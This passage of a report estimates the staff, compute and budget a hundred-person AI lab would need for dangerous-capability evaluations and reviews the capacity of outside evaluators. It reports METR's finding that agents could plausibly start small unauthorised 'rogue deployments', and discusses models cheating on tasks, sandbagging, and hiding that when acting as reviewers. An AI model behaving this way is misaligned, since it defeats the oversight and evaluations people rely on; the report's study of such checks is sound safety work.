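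METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Outside artificial scenarios, it found no case of agents taking extreme actions to gain long-term power. Because METR assessed whole companies, it could repeat the assessment at intervals without waiting for a model release.

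The second assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered one company in more depth and took several months. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic gave METR data on each stage of training, the compute it used, the scores of internal models, its own analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed staff.

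METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Some of the unredacted evidence could not have come from testing public models. Mowshowitz points out that the public models' scores alone are consistent with a steady pace and a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

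A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. They must improve three times as fast if they used to account for half of progress, and two and a half times as fast if they accounted for two thirds.

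Better methods require both research work and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and experimental compute doesn't speed up, research work must rise by the square of the desired gain. Cotra allows for a gain of two to three times, so the work must rise by four to nine times. The easiest ideas also run out faster, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Each step depends on assumptions that could be wrong, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain.

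Naam's figures and METR's assessment could both be right, even though models that reliably manage only a few minutes of real work seem too limited to transform research. A researcher can run many agents, discard the failures, and still get far more done, especially if results are quick to check. A short time horizon on real work is therefore poor evidence that a company's research isn't accelerating.

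Test scores can't establish whether a company has met Anthropic's threshold for automated research. As Cotra describes it, a company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based mainly on what it expected from future models.

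### What a small lab can see about itself

A lab of one hundred people can answer some of these questions about itself more easily than Anthropic or Google can. It may have one main cluster and about twenty people who start large jobs, so one engineer could check every day that each job has an owner and a purpose. If the check found nothing wrong, that would be good evidence against a large rogue deployment but weaker evidence against a small one. The lab probably has nobody whose main role is to look for rogue deployments.

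The lab can also interview everyone who does research. Large companies rely on surveys, and when METR (2026) reviewed the one in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the results provided little information about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Interviewing everyone removes the sampling error, but it doesn't make people better judges of their own speed, and in a company this small they may all have a stake in the answer.

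At a small lab, the engineers who built the model also know whether test tasks got into the training data and what behaviour they rewarded during training. They could complete something like METR's assurance checklist in an afternoon, while a large company would have to gather the answers from several teams.

Acceleration is much harder for a small lab to measure. METR could compare Anthropic's progress with that of earlier years because Anthropic had a long series of models. A young company may have only two or three models and no record from before AI helped with research. Changes in compute can also hide the effect of AI. If a lab increased its compute tenfold, as Safe Superintelligence planned to, nobody could easily tell how much of its progress came from AI assistance.

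The lab's engineers may also use a competitor's model for much of their work, in which case a speed-up would show little about what their own model can do. But their choice of model is useful evidence. If engineers can use either model and keep choosing the competitor's for research, their own is probably weaker at it. If they start switching to their own, the lab has good reason to run a full autonomy evaluation. These choices are easy to track, though price and habit also influence them.

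The lab can run its evaluations on Hawk, METR's open-source platform for running tests at scale, and use METR's published analysis code and data. It could then focus on tasks and on reading transcripts. METR keeps some of its tasks private, so the lab would need METR's help to use those. Before each training run, the lab should write down how capable it expects the new model to be, how much compute it will use, and which parts of the work agents did. After a few models, it would have the start of a record like the one METR used at Anthropic.

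## How many people and how much compute a lab of one hundred would need

Public estimates of the cost of such testing are rough. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that thorough and timely evaluation costs perhaps millions of dollars a year, but gave no breakdown. This report's own breakdown, below, uses published prices where they exist and stated assumptions where they don't. It separates one-off costs, such as writing tasks, from costs the lab must pay again for every model, such as compute. A lab near the frontier would probably have to replace many tasks every year as models become too capable for them, so calling the cost of writing them one-off is slightly optimistic.

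### The compute for one round of tests

The compute bill is the product of five numbers:

cost = tasks × attempts × configurations × model versions × cost per attempt

A configuration is one combination of scaffold, tools and settings. The lab needs to test several versions of the model because an early version may be weaker than the one it releases. If it plans to publish the weights, it also needs to test a version with further training, including training not to refuse requests.

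In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. In Irregular's parallel study, the average ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to about $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

Suppose the lab has 100 tasks and gives the model 10 attempts at each in 3 configurations. That makes 3,000 attempts, which at $10 each would cost $30,000 for one version of the model and $90,000 for three. At $60 per attempt, testing three versions would cost $540,000.

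These are small sums for a company that trains large models. Arcee AI spent about $20 million on four models, so $90,000 is less than 2% of its average cost per model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) uses a rate of $2.50 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, and at that rate $90,000 buys 36,000 chip-hours. A lab with a thousand such chips could finish the attempts in a day and a half if it ran them in parallel and none took longer than that.

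AISI's average of $10 per attempt looks suspiciously low. Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.1 was $15 per million input tokens, so 50 million tokens would cost $750. AISI's average is much lower partly because many attempts end before the limit. Agents also reread the same text at every step, and providers usually charge much less for stored text. A small lab testing its own model pays for hardware rather than paying list prices, but it should still measure its own cost per attempt before relying on AISI's figure.

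Ten attempts also leave a lot of room for chance. Ruling out a success rate above 1% takes 299 attempts per task. For ten especially important tasks in one configuration, that would cost about $30,000, as much as the whole basic round for one version. The lab can afford this for a few tasks that would decide whether the model is above a threshold, but doing it for every task would be wasteful.

### Why longer tasks need more tokens

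AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the time people need for a task with the fewest tokens any AI agent used to complete it, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks. Token use grew roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. These rise faster than the formula implies, so they are best read as orders of magnitude. Token use also varies widely between tasks, and AISI has tested the relationship between task length and tokens only in cyber and software.

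A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. By the formula, a task ten times as long would need at least 150 to 300 million tokens, so a model limited to 50 million would fail it however capable it was.

When AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate, rose from about 2 hours to 14. If costs fall in proportion to the limit, using the lower limit would cut the lab's compute bill from $90,000 to about $4,500, but the lab would report a horizon about one seventh as long.

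The token budget also affects comparisons between models. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so AISI's estimate of progress over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger limit. A lab that wants to show its model is weaker than one already evaluated should therefore give both the same large budget, because the newer model's advantage might not appear with a small one.

Each improvement also takes more tokens than the last. AISI found that every doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. Gaining another 5 points would take a total budget of 100 million tokens, and 5 more would take 200 million.

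Larger budgets don't help everywhere. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested models on seven benchmarks with limits well above the usual ones:

- On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average.
- On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.
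- On HealthBench, a medical test, all six models levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens.
- On AISI's 71 short cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million.

Extra spending may also affect performance differently in defensive security work than in attack. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, the capture-the-flag benchmark, generally rose with spending, though unevenly. On a defensive test called BOTS v1, more expensive runs didn't necessarily score higher.

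A small lab can use these differences to save money. It could give the model a very large budget on about ten tasks of each type, plot success against tokens, and use the point where the curve flattens as the token limit for the remaining tasks. Irregular proposes a related measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If two of ten attempts succeed and each attempt costs $10, the cost per success is $50. This figure usually falls and then rises as the budget grows, and extra tokens start to bring poor returns at the low point.

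That is a sensible guide to efficient testing, but a lab should test further before claiming to have ruled out a dangerous capability. An attacker who expects to make $100,000 from a break-in won't give up after spending $50. For cyber tasks, where the curve may not flatten, the lab should publish the whole curve and the budget at which it stopped.

### What published benchmarks cost

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* collects the costs of running well-known benchmarks. Most figures in the table cover one run. The last column multiplies them by eight because agents' results vary so much between runs.

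| Benchmark | What one run covers | One run | Eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 machine-learning research problems (chips only) | $140–$840 | $1,120–$6,720 |
| GAIA | General assistant tasks | Up to $2,829 | Up to $22,600 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | $5,500 | $44,000 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | $9,500 | $76,000 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 benchmarks, 9 models | $40,000 | $320,000 |

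The leaderboard's $320,000 covers nine models, or about $36,000 per model for eight runs of nine benchmarks. This is close to the $30,000 estimated above for one version.

These costs are a serious obstacle for academic groups. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) covered only fourteen problems because of the cost of giving each of four agents five sessions of 100 million tokens on every problem. The lab in the example would allow up to five times as many tokens for one version of its model, but it also owns or rents a training cluster.

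Developers can save less on agent benchmarks than on older question-and-answer benchmarks. Researchers have cut the cost of question-and-answer benchmarks to a hundredth of the original or less while ranking models in nearly the same order. The best reported method for agent benchmarks cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5, by keeping only the tasks that models solved in 30% to 70% of past attempts. This works for ranking models, but it discards the hardest tasks, which a developer most needs to tell whether a model is near a dangerous threshold.

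Choosing a good scaffold saves more. In one study, costs differed 33-fold between agent set-ups on identical tasks, and the expensive ones weren't reliably better. On GAIA, one agent scored 28.5% for $2,828 while another scored 57.6% for $1,686. The lab therefore needs an engineer who can find a strong scaffold before it spends money on thousands of attempts.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Price of Progress* that each year the price of reaching a given score falls by a factor of five to ten, while the price of running the newest frontier models rises by a factor of three to eighteen. Last year's tests will become cheap to run, but a lab near the frontier will need longer tests and will run them on a more expensive model.

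### Tasks, human baselines and the test environment

The 100 tasks in the example could include 60 borrowed from public sets and 40 written privately so that their answers aren't online. If an expert takes an average of one week to write and check each private task, at $200 an hour, the 40 tasks cost $320,000. That estimate is for ordinary tasks, and a hardened cyber range or a new set of virology questions would cost far more.

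The lab also needs to pay people to set human baselines for its private tasks. The Stanford project described earlier pays security experts about $200 an hour, and The Decoder reports that METR assumed $150 an hour for people who speed up the training of a small language model.

Failed attempts roughly double the human hours needed. METR's original time-horizon study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 558 human attempts at the longer tasks, of which 286 succeeded. The table below assumes that the lab wants three successes per task, that half the attempts fail, and that failures take as long as successes.

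| Time a person needs | Cost per task at $150 an hour | Cost per task at $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $900 | $1,200 |
| 8 hours | $7,200 | $9,600 |
| 27 hours | $24,300 | $32,400 |
| 270 hours | $243,000 | $324,000 |

Suppose 20 of the lab's private tasks take one hour, 15 take eight hours and 5 take 27 hours. Baselines for all 40 would cost about $250,000 at the lower rate and $330,000 at the higher one, with the five longest tasks accounting for about half of that. A baseline for a single 270-hour task would cost about as much as those for the other 40, so a small lab would have to rely on estimates for work of that length.

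The lab may also struggle to find the people. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR recruits mainly through its staff's professional networks. Candidates need a degree from a leading university or more than three years' experience, and must pass a qualifying task in their field. A lab with one security engineer has a much smaller network to recruit from.

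The lab should include the failed human attempts it has paid for when it estimates how long tasks take. Counting only successes, as METR does, makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raised models' estimated time horizons by 28% to 47%. Ignoring failures therefore makes a model look less capable than it is, which could lead the lab to wrongly rule out a dangerous capability.

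Estimates take fewer resources, and AI can help make them. For the training-speed work, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately asked Claude Opus 4.6 to judge the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. The agreement is encouraging, though METR stressed that the number was very uncertain.

The last one-off cost is the test environment, which consists of isolated machines, logging and protected storage. No published price fits a lab of this size, so the $200,000 used here is an assumption. It excludes the staff time needed to build the environment.

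### How many people

Staffing needs are harder to estimate because they depend on how much of the testing the lab does itself. The table gives the number of full-time posts in three cases. These numbers are judgements based on the work described in the previous sections.

In the low case, the model is well behind the frontier. The lab screens it, compares it with a model that others have evaluated, and runs deeper tests only where a score exceeds a cut-off. In the middle case, the model is near the frontier and the lab runs full evaluations in all three domains, but rents its cyber ranges and hires most of its biologists by the day. In the high case, the model is at the frontier and the lab builds most of its own tests.

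| Role | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber specialists | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Biologists | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| Autonomy and AI research | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Elicitation engineers | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Infrastructure engineers | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Security | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| Leadership and reporting | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| **Total** | **3** | **11** | **22** |
| **Share of one hundred staff** | **3%** | **11%** | **22%** |

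The low case is enough for screening, but not for ruling out a dangerous capability in a model close to a threshold. A quarter-time biologist, in practice a consultant who comes in about once a week, can check that the lab chose sensible tests but can't investigate a surprising result.

The middle case requires eleven people. If sixty of the lab's one hundred employees are technical staff, that is nearly a fifth of them, and most of the eleven could otherwise be improving the model.

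The team can't shrink much by combining jobs, because a virologist can't judge whether a browser exploit nearly worked. Security also needs its own staff. METR (2026) described two incidents in its own systems that year. Attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a substantial bill, and later somebody systematically probed its infrastructure and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. A lab that stores hazardous transcripts and unreleased weights has more to lose from a breach.

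The amount of transcript reading required is a useful check on whether eleven is realistic. The middle case produces 9,000 attempts, of which 1,800 are on the 20 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. Suppose the model appears to succeed in half of those 1,800. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. At that rate, about 144 of the lab's 900 apparent successes would be false, and someone would have to read all 900 transcripts to identify them.

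Reading 900 transcripts at half an hour each takes 450 hours. Reading one in twenty of the other attempts adds about 200 hours. The total of about 650 hours is about 81 working days, or nearly twelve days each for the seven people in the first four rows of the table. They would need longer, because not all of them can read transcripts in each other's subjects. The cluster could finish its part of the work in a day and a half.

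### The whole budget

The next table combines these estimates for a lab that evaluates two models a year, at an assumed cost of $300,000 per employee, including overheads. Senior specialists can cost much more. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised a salary of about $550,000 a year for a head of preparedness to lead its work on severe risks (Fortune, 2025).

| Item | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
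| Staff, per year | $900,000 | $3,300,000 | $6,600,000 |
| Private tasks, one-off | $80,000 | $320,000 | $800,000 |
| Human baselines, one-off | $29,000 | $330,000 | $966,000 |
| Test environment, one-off | $50,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Compute, per model | $10,000 | $90,000 | $990,000 |
| Outside specialists, per model | $16,000 | $96,000 | $240,000 |
| **First year, two models** | **$1.1 million** | **$4.5 million** | **$11.3 million** |

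The low case has 10 private tasks and the high case has 100, including 15 that each take a person 27 hours. Outside specialists work 10, 60 or 150 days per model, depending on the case, at $200 an hour. The totals leave out rented cyber ranges and the fees of third-party evaluators.

Compute costs much more in the high case, partly because every ordinary attempt costs $60, AISI's upper limit, for a total of $540,000. The lab also adds five open-ended research tasks and gives each of three model versions three attempts at each of them. METR let each agent spend up to $10,000 on compute in its training-speed test, so these 45 attempts would cost $450,000 at that price.

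The middle and high totals fit Cottier's rough figure of millions of dollars a year. Staff account for 73% of the middle total and compute for 4%. A company like Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $7 billion, could afford even the high total, but the middle total would equal more than a fifth of what Arcee AI spent on its first four models.

### How large developers staff this work

OpenAI board member Zico Kolter testified in court in 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at the company, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). Palazzolo's organisation chart *OpenAI*, last updated in July 2026, puts total staff at roughly 4,500, so about 4% worked on safety. The share who test for dangerous capabilities must be smaller, because safety staff also include people who train models to follow human values, write the rules for model behaviour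 and investigate misuse.

A lab of one hundred that copied that ratio would have four or five people for all its safety work. That is slightly more than the low case needs for evaluation alone and less than half of what the middle case needs. The amount of testing needed depends on the model and the threats, not on the size of the company, so a small company needs a much larger share of its staff to do it.

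A closer comparison is Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which assesses catastrophic risks in the company's models. In December 2024, Schechner reported in the Wall Street Journal that the team had grown to 11 people. That is exactly the number in the middle case, but the match is partly luck. The models of 2024 were much weaker and needed shorter tests, and the team also did other research, including a project in which Claude ran a small shop in the office for about a month.

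More than eleven people did the testing, though. Anthropic worked with Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, on cyber evaluations of its Claude 4 models. For earlier biological studies, it brought in outside biodefence experts. In a job advertisement for 2026, Anthropic still called the red team "small". A large developer can evidently keep its core team small if it can draw on partners and on colleagues elsewhere in the company.

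OpenAI's organisation supports dividing the work by subject. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which OpenAI denied. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputed that senior staff in different teams had taken responsibility for areas such as biology and cyber. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety.

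A small lab would find it hard to appoint three such leaders. In the middle case its biology lead would have nobody to lead.

The autonomy row may allow too few people for a lab at the frontier. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, equipment and access to internal tools so that they could examine its systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). That is more people than the high case allows for all autonomy work, though Anthropic has many more agents and projects to examine than a lab of one hundred would.

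### More frequent releases

Each extra model in the middle case adds $186,000 for compute and outside specialists, so going from two models a year to six would raise the budget from $4.5 million to about $5.3 million. If money were the only constraint, the lab could test every release.

Time is a much tighter limit. Suppose a full evaluation takes the team six weeks: two to prepare tasks and tune elicitation on an early version, three to run the tests and read the transcripts, and one to write up and debate the results. In a year of 46 working weeks, the lab would have the following time left.

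| Models per year | Weeks on evaluations | Weeks left for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 34 |
| 4 | 24 | 22 |
| 6 | 36 | 10 |
| 8 | 48 | None |

The team's other work includes replacing tasks that the last model solved, updating threat models, and repairing the test environment. A team that evaluates six models a year would have ten weeks left for this work, so it would probably keep using old tests after they had become too easy. The evaluations would still happen on schedule, but their scores would gradually become less informative.

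The lab could reserve full evaluations for large changes, much as METR's template does. A lab that releases a minor update every month could run short automated tests on each and full evaluations twice a year. It would need to watch for updates that change the model more than they seem to, since further training can improve a model considerably with little compute.

### How far AI can help

AI could save the most work in coding and reading transcripts. Models can write the software for a test environment from a specialist's description, adapt a scaffold, rerun attempts that failed because a tool crashed, and search thousands of transcripts for cheating. If this halved the work in elicitation and saved less elsewhere, the middle case might need eight people instead of eleven, still including the biologist and the security engineer.

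Models are worse at deciding what to test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, though the best model's work was borderline acceptable. A lab still needs a specialist to choose each task, but it can then reasonably ask a model to build it.

If a model chooses the test tasks and it learned from data similar to the tested model's, both may overlook the same route to harm. The tests will then miss an ability that a human attacker might draw out. The scoring program could likewise reject an unusual solution that works. A specialist should therefore list the routes to harm before seeing the model's suggestions.

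A second transcript reviewer helps less if it makes the same errors as the first. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of the 144 false successes in the example, or about 14. A second reviewer with the same miss rate and independent errors would leave one or two undetected, but a copy of the first would miss the same 14. With two models from different companies, the number missed would probably fall somewhere in between, because developers train on overlapping data and sometimes on each other's output.

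Choosing a reviewer is difficult for a small lab. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model monitored another for signs of a hidden second task, and how often it noticed depended partly on the relative strength of the two models. If a lab uses its own model to review itself, the reviewer is no stronger than the model under review, and a model that is underperforming on purpose also has a reason to hide this when reviewing. A stronger model from a competitor would probably catch more, but the lab would have to send hazardous transcripts to another company, whose safeguards might block the biological ones.

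The lab can measure how well its AI reviewer works. Engineers could plant transcripts with known cheating and count how many the reviewer finds. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts the reviewer passed. If they find no errors in 300 of these, the true error rate is probably below 1%, by the formula used for repeated failures. Reading those 300 takes about 150 hours, and also reading 270 flagged successes brings the total to 285 hours, instead of 650.

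### Which resource runs out first

In the middle case, the lab will run short of specialist time first, especially in the few weeks between the end of training and the release. Doubling the testing compute for two models would cost $180,000 a year, less than one employee. But to double the number of people who can read a virology transcript, the lab would have to find another virologist, and offering a higher salary wouldn't make one available by the release date.

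The next constraint is good private tasks, which depend largely on the same people. Contractors can write and attempt them, but someone at the lab has to decide which abilities matter and notice when a task has become too easy. A lab with Arcee's finances could run out of money almost as early, because eleven salaries are a large expense for a company that doesn't yet have much revenue.

Compute could become a larger constraint if tests keep getting longer. If the cost of running frontier models rose eighteenfold in a year, the top of Gundlach and colleagues' range, the middle case's annual compute bill would rise from $180,000 to $3.2 million, about as much as its staff costs. At the bottom of the range, the bill would rise to only $540,000. The lab would have to pay part of that increase even if it hired nobody, because tests with a small token budget understate what a strong model can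 do.

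## What outside evaluators can supply and what the lab must keep

A lab that can't hire a second virologist before its release date can look for an outside organisation that already employs several, but there aren't many. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of third-party evaluators, has twelve members (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*). *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that ordinary contractors such as Booz Allen also test AI systems for clients. But *Third-Party Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes the field as young, with few organisations able to do rigorous and secure work on frontier models.

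### Who the evaluators are

Seven organisations are especially relevant to a lab that tests for cyberattack, biological weapons and autonomy.

| Evaluator | Main work | Size | Who pays | Has worked on models from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Autonomy and AI research | 25 technical and 7 operations staff, plus leaders and policy staff (November 2026) | Donors; no money from AI companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon |
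| Apollo Research | Scheming, in which a model hides its aims | 3 people in San Francisco, besides its London staff (May 2026) | Investors and some philanthropy; OpenAI offers payment | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Irregular | Cyber | — | OpenAI offers payment | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| SecureBio | Biology | — | OpenAI offers payment | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| EquiStamp | Building tests for other evaluators | Contractors, by project | Clients | Clients include METR and AISI |
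| AISI | All three domains, and safeguards | Over 100 technical staff (2026) | British government | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI |
| CAISSI | Government testing, including cyber | $10 million a year (November 2026) | US government | OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, Moonshot AI |

AISI has about as many technical staff as a small lab has employees. By spring 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT, the government department it belongs to. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts AISI's government backing at £360 million.

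CAISI, the American centre mentioned earlier, is now called CAISSI. Its budget is about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A small lab might still learn something from a CAISSI test, but it couldn't count on having a public report to show others.

A small lab can't buy METR's time, because METR accepts free use of models from AI companies but no funding. METR also doesn't seem short of money. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. According to its *Updates*, by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

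Apollo is easier to hire in principle. It became a for-profit public benefit corporation in January because it expected demand for its evaluations to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply (Apollo Research, 2026). By May, however, evaluations had become the second priority of its scheming research, behind studying how scheming arises (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026).

EquiStamp's problem, by contrast, is cash flow. It pays its contractors every week, but its clients pay 30 to 180 days after the invoice, according to Manifund's *Operating capital for AI safety evaluation infrastructure*, a funding request. Ten contractors at $200 an hour cost $80,000 a week, so if a client took 180 days to pay, EquiStamp would spend about $2 million before receiving the first payment. A small lab could help by paying in advance, which would make it an attractive customer.

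No developer in the table is known to have as few as one hundred people, so the table has no known example of a lab that size obtaining a full evaluation. One may have done so privately, since these contracts are often confidential. Once a lab publishes its weights, any evaluator can test the model without the lab's permission, but by then the result can't affect the release.

### Short access and scarce staff

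Evaluators told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share one access point with other testers, and it capped how much anyone could use the model.

Suppose an evaluator wants to run 3,000 attempts that use 5 million tokens each, or 15 billion in all. If three testers share an access point that handles a million tokens a minute, each gets a third of that, and the attempts take 31 days. An evaluator with one week of access would finish less than a quarter of them. (These figures are invented, but AISI's limit of 50 million tokens per attempt is ten times higher.)

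Developers also keep changing their models and safeguards until late in the process. AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the windows were short and access was limited because developers take part voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side". A small lab can choose to do better by offering a month of access, a dedicated access point and free compute. As the previous section showed, compute costs little compared with staff.

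It can do much less about the shortage of people. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies to work there. The largest developers are also taking up more of the evaluators' time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November. The six METR employees with desks at Anthropic equal about a quarter of METR's technical staff.

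### How many full evaluations the field could do

A full evaluation covers three domains, so the domain with the least capacity sets the limit.

METR has most of the capacity for autonomy evaluations. Under the previous section's assumption, a full evaluation takes eleven people six weeks. If four of them work on autonomy, that part takes 24 person-weeks. If evaluators spend the same amount of time again replacing tasks that have become too easy, each autonomy evaluation takes METR 48 person-weeks. METR could then do six evaluations a year with a quarter of its 25 technical staff on this work for 46 weeks, or twelve with half of them.

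AISI tested 30 models in a little under two and a half years, or about twelve a year. Some of those tests were brief. If between a third and a half were full evaluations in both cyber and biology, AISI did four to six of these a year. If Irregular can do as many in cyber, and SecureBio as many in biology, each domain has capacity for eight to twelve full evaluations a year.

The field could therefore fully evaluate about six to twelve models a year. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, especially since the figures for Irregular and SecureBio are guesses. Apollo Research adds nothing to the total because it specialises in testing for scheming. However, it advertised for an engineer to run evaluation campaigns "every couple of weeks", which shows how fast a team can work once its tests are ready.

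In practice the number is lower. By early November 2026, METR had listed only two pre-release model evaluations that year. Its staff had also reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports four times, spent three weeks each at Anthropic and OpenAI testing the systems that monitor agents, and assessed four companies for the Frontier Risk Report. OpenAI and Anthropic together released at least a dozen models in 2026, enough to use up the whole field's capacity. Ten small labs with two models each would need twenty more evaluations.

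### What access costs the developer

Letting outsiders test a model also takes the lab's own staff time. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed three levels of access and matched them to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

- Access Level 1 is "black-box": evaluators send prompts and read what comes back. They also get earlier versions of the model, a version trained without refusals, the model's written reasoning, and the option of switching off filters. The developer tells them in outline what was in the training data and which safeguards it uses. This level might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
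- Access Level 2 is "grey-box". Evaluators can also train the model further on their own data, change how it selects each token, and see the probabilities it gives to possible tokens. The developer describes its own tests in detail. Charnock and colleagues suggest this level for a significant jump in capability, and think frontier companies could already provide it.
- Access Level 3 is "white-box". Evaluators can inspect the model's internal calculations, and they receive full internal reports, test transcripts and a detailed breakdown of the training data. It might suit a model whose release depends on the result. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

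Evaluators get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at the third. In practice, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

Deeper access can partly make up for limited testing time. If a model gives the right one-word answer to a question 1% of the time, an evaluator may have to ask hundreds of times to be confident of seeing it. An evaluator who can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers can read off the 1% after asking once. This works for short answers but not for a cyberattack with thousands of steps.

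Charnock and colleagues warn that giving evaluators wider access could strain a company's staff, who would have to set up the safeguards, oversee the work and deal with the evaluators. They suggest appointing one person as a liaison. Two METR reviews give some idea of the work involved. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions about the risk report. For an earlier review, METR (2025) also interviewed key employees. If each answer took two hours, 25 questions would take one employee about six working days.

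The table gives rough estimates, in person-days, for one evaluator. It assumes the liaison works half-time for 20 business days at the first two levels and 30 at the third.

| Developer's work | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Engineering | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Security and contracts | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Documents and answers | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| **Total** | **24** | **43** | **77** |

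One evaluator is unlikely to be enough. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for companies to use several organisations with different expertise. If a lab gives three evaluators Level 2 access, it can reuse the engineering and security work but must repeat the rest for each one. The total is about 87 person-days per model, or two people working full time for two months.

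A lab that plans to publish its weights won't need to keep them secret for long, so it can give evaluators a copy of the model and avoid most of the engineering at Level 3. The evaluators then need their own hardware, and they need very good security in case the lab decides after the tests not to publish.

### Three uses of an outside assessment

In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum divides what outsiders can do into three functions.

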